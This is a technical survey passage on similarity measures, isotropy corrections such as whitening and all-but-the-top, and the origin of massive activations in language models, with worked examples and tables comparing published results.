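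A few directions can also dominate more elaborate similarity measures. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two layers using the dot products between all pairs of inputs, after subtracting the mean. According to *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), CKA between neighboring layers of LLaMA-2 chat models mostly reflects the top three principal components.

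A baseline of random directions also makes cosines look more significant than they are. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the updates from adjacent layers often point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For random Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, even −0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. When they instead drew real updates independently from each layer, a typical opposing pair, with a cosine around −0.2, was only about three standard deviations out.

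### Comparing steering vectors and probes

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behavior. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) computed these vectors by averaging the differences in hidden states between paired inputs, such as happy and sad sentences. The subtraction cancels any offset that the hidden states share. This matters in UniAR, one of the paper's models, where random text tokens had an average cosine of 0.75, which fell to 0.17 after rescaling and centering. The happy–sad vectors from text and from images had a cosine of 0.47 with each other.

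Variation in an outlier dimension does not cancel as reliably, because its average can differ between two sets of examples by chance. A good baseline would come from shuffling the happy and sad labels and recomputing the vectors. Zeng and colleagues used random directions instead. This choice is unlikely to matter for a cosine of 0.47 but could matter for one below 0.1. Angle also predicted behavior only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well a vector worked in the other medium.

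*Probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states, need a different comparison. Take two probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). Their cosine is 0.98. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the second of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' readings have a correlation of −0.98. The correlation between readings,

$$\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\, w_2}},$$

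shows whether two probes agree on real data. Unlike the angle between their weights, it stays the same if one rescales a coordinate and adjusts the weights to match.

### A procedure for similarity analysis

1. **Look at the coordinates first.** Compute each one's mean, variance and share of the average cosine. Remove the top one to three by share, then separately by variance, and calculate $r^2$ each time. A low value means that a few coordinates determine the result.
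2. **Check the first token.** Repeat the analysis without the first position and any other spike tokens.
3. **Compare raw, centered and standardized cosines.** Estimate the means and standard deviations from a large, varied sample, not just from the items under comparison. Use rank correlation if no such sample is available.
4. **Look within groups as well as across them.** In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data, centering raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within all three types of group tested.
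5. **Take the baseline from the same model and layer.** Use random pairs of real vectors for hidden states and shuffled labels for steering vectors.
6. **Test the conclusion without angles.** If the claim is about meaning, compare it with human judgments. If it is about what the model uses, remove the layer or add the direction and measure the change in output.

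## Restoring isotropy and whether it helps

Standardization cannot remove a strong direction that is spread across many coordinates, but several other corrections can. All of them make vectors more isotropic by at least one measure, but their effect on performance ranges from large gains to large losses. This effect depends largely on whether the next step compares the vectors directly or passes them to a trainable layer.

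### Removing the mean and the leading components

The simplest correction replaces each vector $x$ with $x-\mu$. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, took this further for static word embeddings. In the embeddings they studied, the mean was between a sixth and half as long as the average vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still held much of the variance. Their procedure, *all-but-the-top*, subtracts the mean, computes the principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the centered vectors, and removes the first $D$ of them:

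$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} u_i u_i^\top (x-\mu).$$

Mu and Viswanath recommend setting $D$, the number of directions to remove, to about 1% of the number of dimensions. Their procedure discards the strongest directions, whereas dimensionality reduction usually discards the weakest. They justify this by showing that the first two components largely encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

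As printed, the algorithm projects the original vector $x$, not the centered one, onto the directions it removes. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) does the same, while *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) centers the vectors first. Projecting $x$ leaves every vector with the same value, $-u_i^\top\mu$, along each removed direction $u_i$, which creates a new common offset.

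### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1. Write the covariance as $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances. *PCA whitening* rotates the centered vectors onto these components and divides each component by its standard deviation. *ZCA whitening* then rotates the result back, which keeps it close to the original coordinates:

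$$z_{\text{PCA}} = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x-\mu), \qquad z_{\text{ZCA}} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x-\mu).$$

*WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied the PCA version to sentence embeddings, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples for language models.

Any matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$ whitens the data. The dot product of two whitened vectors is always $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$, so PCA and ZCA whitening give identical cosines. The choice between them matters only if a later step depends on the axes, such as training a sparse autoencoder with Adam.

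The toy clouds show how the corrections differ:

| Correction | Cloud A, (10±1, ±1, ±1) | Cloud B, (±10, ±1, ±1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Restores the cube | Changes nothing |
| Also remove PC1 | Flattens the cube along an arbitrary direction | Leaves a flat square, (0, ±1, ±1) |
| Whiten | Restores the cube | Restores the cube |

Whitening works on the other two clouds but fails on cloud C, where one point lies at (1000, 0, 0). That point gives the first coordinate a standard deviation of 314, so whitening shrinks the difference between +1 and −1 in that coordinate to 0.006. The IsoScore of the whole cloud becomes exactly 1, even though the eight ordinary points now lie almost in a plane.

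Whitening also amplifies noise. Suppose that cloud B has a fourth coordinate that is ±0.01 at random. Whitening multiplies it by 100, and the noise then accounts for a quarter of the total variance. One remedy is to keep only the leading components. Another is *Soft-ZCA*, which Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024), in *Isotropy Matters*, created by adding a constant $\epsilon$ to every variance:

$$W = U(\Lambda + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top .$$

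With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise accounts for only 0.04% of the variance, while the other three coordinates still come out nearly equal.

### Flows and clusters

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed BERT-flow, a nonlinear correction. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible neural network $f$ that turns draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian into realistic data. BERT-flow leaves BERT unchanged and trains the flow to maximize the likelihood of BERT's sentence embeddings $u$,

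$$\log p\!\left(f^{-1}(u)\right) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(u)}{\partial u}\right|,$$

where $p$ is the Gaussian density. The first term rewards mapping embeddings close to the origin, and the second penalizes squeezing them together. The vector $f^{-1}(u)$ then replaces the embedding. If $f$ could only be linear plus a constant, the best solution would be whitening, so BERT-flow generalizes it.

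The cluster-wise method of Rajaee and Pilehvar groups the vectors with k-means and applies all-but-the-top within each cluster, subtracting the cluster's mean and removing its leading components. As Hämmerl and colleagues describe it, the original version used 27 clusters and removed 12 components from each. The method erases the differences between cluster means. With two clusters, k-means splits cloud B into its left and right halves, and subtracting their means makes (10, 1, 1) and (−10, 1, 1) identical. Erasing these differences helps if the clusters reflect something irrelevant, such as the language of a sentence, but does harm if they reflect its topic.

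### Gains on similarity and search

Early evidence for these corrections came from similarity benchmarks, which measure how well the cosine between two vectors correlates with human ratings. Mu and Viswanath tested word2vec and GloVe on seven sets of word pairs. All-but-the-top improved every score except one, by an average of about 2 points. On sentence similarity, where each sentence vector was the average of its word vectors, GloVe's score rose from 49.2 to 56.8, but word2vec's rose only from 60.9 to 61.5. Scores on analogies such as "Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to Texas" hardly improved, because solving them involves subtracting vectors, which already cancels a common offset.

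The problem was more obvious with BERT. On the STS-B benchmark, averaging BERT's last-layer hidden states scored 47.3, while averaging GloVe vectors scored 58.0. Averaging BERT's last two layers raised its score to 59.0, and BERT-flow raised that to 70.7. BERT-flow also raised the larger BERT model's score by 12.7 points. Li and colleagues trained these flows on the benchmark's own sentences, without their ratings. A flow trained on other sentences slightly lowered the smaller model's score, to 58.6, but still raised the larger model's by 8.5 points.

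Translation retrieval shows larger gains. Hämmerl and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the English translation of a sentence among 1,000 candidates. Whitening raised XLM-R's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and cluster-wise removal raised it to 69%. Setting 18 large coordinates to zero raised it only to 60%, so outlier dimensions were just part of the problem. Hämmerl and colleagues report that *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) also got better results by applying flows and whitening to BERT's vectors for search queries and documents.

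Diera and colleagues tested Soft-ZCA on code search, in which a model must find the code that matches a written comment. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, so a model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it tenth scores 0.1.

| Model | Ruby | With Soft-ZCA | Go | With Soft-ZCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.006 | 0.236 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| Code Llama | 0.047 | 0.523 | 0.031 | 0.496 |
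| CodeBERT, fine-tuned for search | 0.547 | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.661 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.757 |

Without further training, Soft-ZCA brought Code Llama close to a CodeBERT model fine-tuned for this task on Ruby. The softening was essential for the original CodeBERT, because plain ZCA left its score on Go at 0.002, which suggests that weak, noisy directions had overwhelmed the signal. The improved scores are somewhat optimistic, because Diera and colleagues computed the whitening from the test data and reported scores at the best value of $\epsilon$.

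Sentence-similarity scores are weaker evidence about meaning than they seem. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius gave every token a random vector and represented each sentence by the average of its tokens. After they gave rare tokens more weight and standardized the result, these random vectors averaged 66.4 over several benchmarks, compared with 69.8 for BERT with the same treatment. Most of BERT's corrected score therefore came from the two sentences sharing distinctive tokens, which requires no learned representation.

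### Contrastive training

*Contrastive training* changes the model itself. It takes pairs of texts that should be similar, such as a comment and its code, and minimizes a loss like

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z_i,\,z_j^+)/\tau}},$$

where $z_i^+$ is the partner of $z_i$, the sum runs over the partners of all texts in the batch, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. Raising the numerator pulls partners together. Lowering the denominator pushes unrelated texts apart, which discourages a common offset.

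SimCSE, a BERT model trained contrastively on pairs of sentences with labeled relationships, scored 81.5 on the similarity benchmarks in Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's comparison. The best score from corrections alone was 71.6. The corrections did not improve classification, but SimCSE scored 86.5 on it, compared with 79.9 for BERT. Contrastive training must therefore do more than spread the vectors out.

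Results from code-search models support this. Contrastive fine-tuning raised CodeBERT's score on Ruby from 0.006 to 0.547, but the IsoScore of its code vectors rose only from 0.007 to 0.052. Most of the gain evidently came from learning which texts belong together, not from spreading the variance more evenly.

### The argument for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) make a more general argument for isotropy in *LeJEPA*, a computer vision paper. They train a network to predict the representation of one view of an image from another view. The network could succeed trivially by giving every image the same vector, so they add a penalty that pushes the representations toward an isotropic Gaussian. They argue that this is the best distribution to aim for when the future tasks are unknown.

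For linear models, the argument rests on how precisely one can estimate the weights. Suppose that someone fits a linear model by least squares to $n$ representations whose principal components have variances $\lambda_k$, with label noise of variance $s^2$. The errors in the fitted weights have a total variance of about

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the total variance $\sum_k\lambda_k$ is fixed, $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$ is smallest when all the $\lambda_k$ are equal. For cloud B, with variances of 100, 1 and 1, this sum is 2.01. If the same total variance were spread evenly, each direction would have a variance of 34 and the sum would be 0.09, about 23 times smaller. If the model is also trained with a penalty on large weights, the penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance directions most, which hurts any task that depends on those directions.

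A distribution can have equal variances without being Gaussian, so Balestriero and LeCun give a second argument for the Gaussian shape. They show that for methods that predict from nearby examples, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes average bias among distributions with the same fixed variance, provided that the task is equally likely to vary in any direction.

The conclusion assumes that no direction is more likely than another to matter for a future task, and that the network keeps the total variance fixed. The least-squares result also concerns errors in the weights. The squared error in the predictions averages $s^2d/n$ in $d$ dimensions whatever the variances, because a large error in the weight on a low-variance direction has little effect on the predictions. Isotropy would improve predictions only if the model penalized large weights or otherwise depended on scale.

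The argument also applies to a network that is trained toward the Gaussian from the start and can learn to put useful information in every direction. It doesn't guarantee that whitening will help an already trained language model, whose weakest directions may contain mostly noise.

### Isotropy during fine-tuning

Ding and colleagues tested whether *isotropy calibration*, which means making transformers more isotropic, improves them on ordinary language tasks. They compared BERT-flow's method with two penalties added to the loss during fine-tuning. *Cosine regularization*, which Gao and colleagues used against drifting vocabulary vectors, penalizes the average cosine. *Spectrum control* penalizes differences between the output matrix's singular values and a slowly decreasing curve, to keep a few directions from dominating.

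On the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks, only two of 100 comparisons between a calibrated model and the original showed a statistically significant improvement. At the 0.05 threshold used, chance alone would produce two or three.

The results for translation from English to Romanian and German to English, and for summarizing news articles, were no better:

| Fine-tuning method | English–Romanian (BLEU) | German–English (BLEU) | Summarization (ROUGE-1) |
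|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.2 | 22.8 | 38.2 |
| Cosine regularization | 26.1 | 23.0 | 38.2 |
| Spectrum control | 22.9 | 16.3 | 37.4 |

Spectrum control raised the partition score to 1.00 in translation but made the translations much worse. Cosine regularization left both the score and the translations nearly unchanged. These experiments do not show that isotropy itself made the translations worse, because spectrum control also forces a new spectrum on a trained output matrix during a short fine-tuning run.

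Rudman and Eickhoff tried changing isotropy in both directions. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term based on IsoScore\*, the version of IsoScore that is stable in small samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\left(1-\text{IsoScore}^{*}\right).$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the hidden states more isotropic, and a negative one makes them less so. Rudman and Eickhoff calculated the score over hidden states from all layers and fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. With a negative $\lambda$, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons and tied in one.

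However, the average gain was only about 0.35 points, and I-STAR had a tuning advantage. Rudman and Eickhoff searched over six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another setting, and ordinary fine-tuning has neither setting. The results are therefore stronger evidence that raising isotropy hurts than that lowering it helps. These results may not extend to pretraining, which gives a model far more time to adapt.

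In the same experiments, cosine regularization moved the mean of the hidden states toward zero, mostly in one coordinate. It left the variance as uneven as before, and the states' IsoScore\* stayed below 0.01.

### Tight clusters and full isotropy

Mickus and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why isotropy might hurt classification:

1. A good clustering has small distances between points with the same label and large distances between points with different labels.
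2. A linear classifier encourages such clusters. It scores a point $x$ against a class vector $c$ by their dot product, which equals $\tfrac12(\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-\|x-c\|^2)$. For fixed lengths, the score is highest when the point coincides with its class vector, so in the ideal solution each class collapses to a single point.
3. The variance of a coordinate is half the average squared difference between pairs of points in that coordinate.
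4. IsoScore is highest when the vector of variances $v$ points in the same direction as $(1,\dots,1)$. The cosine between these two vectors is $\sum_i v_i/(\sqrt d\,\|v\|)$.
5. Ignoring the denominator, maximizing isotropy means maximizing $\sum_i v_i$, and therefore the distances between all pairs of points, including those with the same label.
6. Clustering requires small distances within each class and isotropy requires large ones, so no arrangement can maximize both unless every point has its own label.

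The argument fails at step 5 because the quantity no longer measures isotropy without the denominator, which Mickus and colleagues acknowledge ignoring. Cloud B has a total variance of 102 and the cube has a total variance of 3, yet only the cube is isotropic. Tight clusters can be perfectly isotropic, as in the earlier example of eight clusters at the corners of a cube.

A weaker claim survives. Because $K$ tight clusters vary in at most $K-1$ directions, their participation ratio is at most $K-1$, and so

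$$\text{IsoScore} \le \frac{K-2}{d-1}.$$

Even for 20 classes in 768 dimensions, the bound is only 0.02. The conflict therefore exists for most classification tasks, which have few labels and many dimensions.

Their experiments confirm the direction of the effect but not its importance for a working model. They optimized the embeddings as free parameters and did not test on held-out data. A classifier can separate real classes that have not collapsed to points, so a model could classify well with an IsoScore above this bound.

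### Whitening before a classifier

In principle, whitening should make no difference to a linear classifier. If the classifier assigns the score $w^\top z + b$ to a whitened vector $z = W(x-\mu)$, then

$$w^\top z + b = (W^\top w)^\top x + \left(b - w^\top W\mu\right).$$

A classifier with weights $W^\top w$ and an adjusted bias gives the original vector the same score that a classifier with weights $w$ gives the transformed vector. As long as every direction has some variance, the original and transformed data allow the same set of classifiers.

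Whitening can greatly reduce classification accuracy. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models and seven datasets. Whitening lowered accuracy in all but one of the 56 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, from 84.5% to 77.3% for an OpenAI embedding model, and from 81.4% to 66.4% for LLaMA2. They note that the loss grows with the number of dimensions.

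Small samples probably explain much of this. LLaMA2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and its largest losses came on two of the three smallest datasets:

| Dataset | Number of examples | LLaMA2 accuracy (%) | After whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 10,664 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| MPQA (opinions) | 10,608 | 88.3 | 78.3 |
| SUBJ (subjectivity) | 10,002 | 96.2 | 86.3 |
| SST-5 (five-level sentiment) | 8,544 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
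| TREC (question types) | 5,956 | 89.3 | 61.0 |
| CR (product reviews) | 3,777 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase pairs) | 1,513 | 72.3 | 66.8 |

When there are no more points than dimensions, exact whitening puts every point at the same distance from every other, whatever the data, so the positions carry no information about the labels. CR has fewer texts than LLaMA2 has dimensions, and whitening lowered LLaMA2's accuracy there to 61%. Always giving the more common label would score about 64%, based on the class sizes that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius list. On MRPC, whitening lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but always giving the more common label would score about 67% there, so LLaMA2 had little accuracy above that baseline to lose. AnglE-LLaMA, which also has 4,096 dimensions, still scored 72% on CR after whitening, so the collapse was not always complete.

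This explanation assumes that Forooghi and colleagues computed the whitening from each dataset separately, as their algorithm suggests. Computing it from a few hundred thousand other sentences would test the explanation. If the loss nearly disappeared, the covariance estimate would be the cause, not isotropy.

Some loss would probably remain even then. A classifier trained by gradient descent on the original vectors tends to learn from high-variance directions first, which helps if those directions carry most of the signal. Whitening removes this tendency, so the classifier can fit noise as easily as signal.

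### Direct comparisons and trained layers

The findings look less contradictory if corrections help only tasks that use angles or distances directly. A common offset affects cosine similarity, but a trained layer can cancel it or rescale a dominant direction. Mickus and colleagues suggest a related distinction between tasks that rank items by degree of similarity and tasks that sort them into classes.

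| Result | How the task uses the vectors | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on word and sentence similarity | Cosine | Yes |
| Gains in translation retrieval and code search | Cosine | Yes |
| No gain from correcting BERT's vectors before classification | Trained layer | Yes |
| No consistent gain from isotropy calibration | Trained layers | Yes, except for the damage from spectrum control |
| Gains for Mu and Viswanath's text classifiers | Trained layers | No |
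| Losses on sentence similarity for S-BERT | Cosine | No |
| Large losses in clustering after whitening | Distance | No |
| Large losses for whitened LLaMA vectors | Trained layer | Only if small samples are to blame |
| Small gains from lowering isotropy with I-STAR | Trained layers | No |

Coupled Adam also fits, since it greatly improved word similarity while barely changing the models' loss.

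The gains for trained text classifiers are less of a problem than they seem. Mu and Viswanath reported that all-but-the-top improved results in 34 of 40 comparisons, but for each corrected score they tried removing between zero and four components and kept the best result. The average gain was only 0.3 points for a convolutional network, compared with 4.8 for the simplest recurrent network. Almost half of the 4.8 points came from a single case, in which accuracy on film reviews rose from 53% to 76%. The uncorrected network had barely learned the task, so the correction probably made training easier, which can help even when a layer could in principle undo the distortion itself.

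Whitening is less useful for models already trained to produce sentence embeddings, such as S-BERT. Hämmerl and colleagues found that it improved S-BERT's translation retrieval slightly, from 85% to 87%, but lowered its scores on all four cross-lingual similarity tests they ran. Forooghi and colleagues likewise found that whitening improved sentence similarity results for BERT and LLaMA but not for models fine-tuned for embeddings. Training had already adjusted the angles between these models' embeddings to reflect meaning, so whitening had little left to correct and could disturb what the models had learned.

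Clustering is the clearest counterexample to the idea that restoring isotropy helps. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius applied k-means, which relies directly on distances, to BERT's vectors for six collections of short texts. Whitening cut the average accuracy from 57.0% to 33.1%. When they computed the whitening from Wikipedia text instead, accuracy was 56.2%.

The limit on directions that constrains tight clusters also explains the difference. Whitening gives each of the $d$ directions a variance of 1 in the data used to compute it. The means of $K$ groups span at most $K-1$ directions, so differences between the groups can account for at most $(K-1)/d$ of the total variance. For a collection of news headlines on four topics, that is 3/768, or 0.4%, so k-means is unlikely to find the topics. Whitening computed from other text does not impose this limit, because the directions that separate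 the topics can still have a variance well above 1 in the headlines.

This account does not cover I-STAR's results. It applies to vectors that stay fixed while something else uses them as input, but I-STAR changes every layer during fine-tuning, so it can also affect which features the model learns. Rudman and Eickhoff propose applying I-STAR throughout pretraining, which would show whether isotropy still lowers performance when the model's representations develop under that constraint from the start.

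## Massive activations: what they are and how the network makes them

The hidden states of most language models include extreme points like the one that makes whitening fail on cloud C. The massive activations that produce these points hardly change from one text to the next, yet setting four of them to zero can destroy a model's ability to predict text. In most of the models studied, one or two early layers create them abruptly, and researchers have traced the process to individual weights.

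### Where the extreme values occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. Often fewer than ten activations among tens of millions qualify. The researchers ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through several models to locate these activations. The magnitudes below come from one layer of each model.

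| Model | Largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token and the first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; then 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

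GPT-2 follows the same pattern as LLaMA2-13B, while Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and LLaMA2-70B follow Mixtral's. In LLaMA2-70B, the largest values exceeded 15,000.

Some vision transformers also have massive activations. In CLIP and DINOv2, they occur in fixed coordinates, but the positions of the affected image patches vary. MAE had none, but its coordinate 927 was large on every token, which makes that coordinate an outlier dimension.

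### Constants that the network needs

Massive activations vary little between texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations were about 1% of the averages. Ordinary activations usually have standard deviations larger than their averages.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models use this small variation. They set the massive activations either to zero or to their average over many texts in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model normally. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, where guessing would score about 40%.

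| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy (%) | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of typical values to zero did no harm. The models evidently depend on the massive activations being present but hardly on how they vary, so Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as fixed biases. The ablations of BERT's outlier dimensions did not include a comparison with setting the values to their average.

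### Written early and canceled late

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations block by block. One or two early *step-up blocks* add them to the residual stream. The middle blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the massive activations persist. Near the end of the network, *step-down blocks* add values of similar size and opposite sign, which brings the hidden state back to an ordinary scale.

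In the table, odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
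| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but attention blocks take part in the canceling.

In between, each block receives almost the same input from every spike token. For example, a token in Llama 2 7B with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in its two massive coordinates has a length of about 2,970, so RMSNorm with gains of one divides every coordinate by about 46. The two large values become 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Normalization therefore removes nearly all the differences between spike tokens, which makes it easy for attention heads to distinguish them from other tokens.

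### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block in a Llama model multiplies two projections of its input. Let $h$ be the normalized input, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be row $i$ of the two input matrices, known as the gate and up-projection matrices. The output in coordinate $k$ is

$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i^\top h)\,(u_i^\top h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

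where $D$ is the output matrix, or *down-projection*. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changed its inputs little overall. Replacing $\text{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$ gives

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top S_k\, h, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\sum_i D_{ki}\left(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top\right).$$

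The matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one of its eigenvalues, $\lambda$, is far larger than the others. If $s$ is the matching eigenvector, with length 1, then

$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda\, d\,\cos^2(s,h),$$

because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ once its gains are folded into the weights. (The paper's last line has $\sqrt d\cos$, which omits the square.)

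Llama 2 7B has $d = 4096$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$ produces an output of $1{,}024\lambda$, while an input with a cosine of 0.02 produces only $1.6\lambda$. A cosine 25 times larger therefore gives an output 625 times larger. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated token would hardly be amplified.

The large eigenvalue comes from the weights of the step-up block, where $D$ has an unusually large entry $D_{ki}$ and the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. If $g_i = as$ and $u_i = bs$ exactly, term $i$ contributes $D_{ki}\,ab\,(s^\top h)^2$, and $\lambda$ is approximately $D_{ki}\,ab$.

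All the massive coordinates of a model share nearly the same direction $s$, so they should rise together in fixed proportions. The earlier measurements in LLaMA2-7B fit this, since the standard deviation was 5.5% of the average in both coordinates, as expected if each value is a constant times the same $(s^\top h)^2$.

### Why almost any first token triggers it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each item in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of items became spike tokens. The same items rarely did when placed later in a text, so position matters far more than meaning.

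The opening token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of exactly 1. The attention block's output then reduces to

$$\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\, h,$$

where $W_V$ computes a head's value vector and $W_O$ carries it back to the residual stream. This is the same linear map in every text. A later token normally receives a mixture of many tokens' values, which depends on the context. Training can therefore shape the early layers so that the fixed map turns first tokens toward $s$, without doing the same to most others.

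The representations of periods and line breaks reach the same direction through nearly the same mechanism. Their embeddings line up with the learned gains of RMSNorm, which makes their normalized vectors unusually long. In many early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, so its attention output resembles that of a first token.

The linear map explains how a network can recognize the first position, but it does not fully explain why so many different embeddings end up near the same direction, $s$. The exceptions are mostly characters from rarely used scripts, whose embeddings have stayed close to their random starting values, so alignment with $s$ seems to need something that ordinary embeddings acquire in training. One candidate is the common offset of the embedding matrix, which the map sends to the same place for every token.

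### The gate and the gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this derivation in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They compared SiLU's inputs with its outputs for first tokens in six models. A cosine similarity near 1 between them would support replacing $\text{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$, if their norms also matched.

| Model | Layer that writes the values | Cosine across SiLU | Gating coordinate and sign | Main columns of $D$ |
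|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 0.97 | 310, positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 0.92 | 717, positive | 2427, 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.86 | 894, positive | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 0.79 | 2, negative | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 0.30 | 4626, negative | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 0.23 | 1395, negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

Only LLaMA-2-7B roughly met the condition, but the derivation could still hold for the other models. The cosine is computed over thousands of terms, but only a few contribute to the massive coordinates. If SiLU leaves those few unchanged, the output is still quadratic. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also gave details only for LLaMA-2-7B and noted that other models differ.

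Mao and colleagues derive a quadratic without this assumption. They vary a single coordinate of the input, $x$, and hold the rest fixed. As $x$ grows, the output approaches

$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} g_{j}\,u_{j}\,\|D_j\| & \text{if } g_j > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $D_j$ is column $j$ of the output matrix, $\omega_j$ is that column scaled to length 1, and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the weights that connect the chosen coordinate to unit $j$. SiLU sends terms with a negative gate weight to zero. Reversing the sign of $x$ selects the other terms, which explains why the trigger has a fixed sign in each model. The simpler formula $\lambda(s^\top h)^2$ can't explain the fixed sign because it gives the same output for $h$ and $-h$.

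Any coordinate has a quadratic limit of this kind. The *gating channel* differs in that nearly all the weight in the sum falls on one column of $D$, or on a few similar ones, whose largest entries lie in the massive coordinates. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of $\alpha_j^2$ for coordinate 894.

In one random sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in magnitude everywhere else. No other token exceeded 1.03 in coordinate 894, so the first token's value there, once squared, is at least 73 times any other token's. Mao and colleagues also fed random vectors into the block. Massive activations appeared when the vector's largest value was in coordinate 894, but not when they moved that value to coordinate 0 or 1742.

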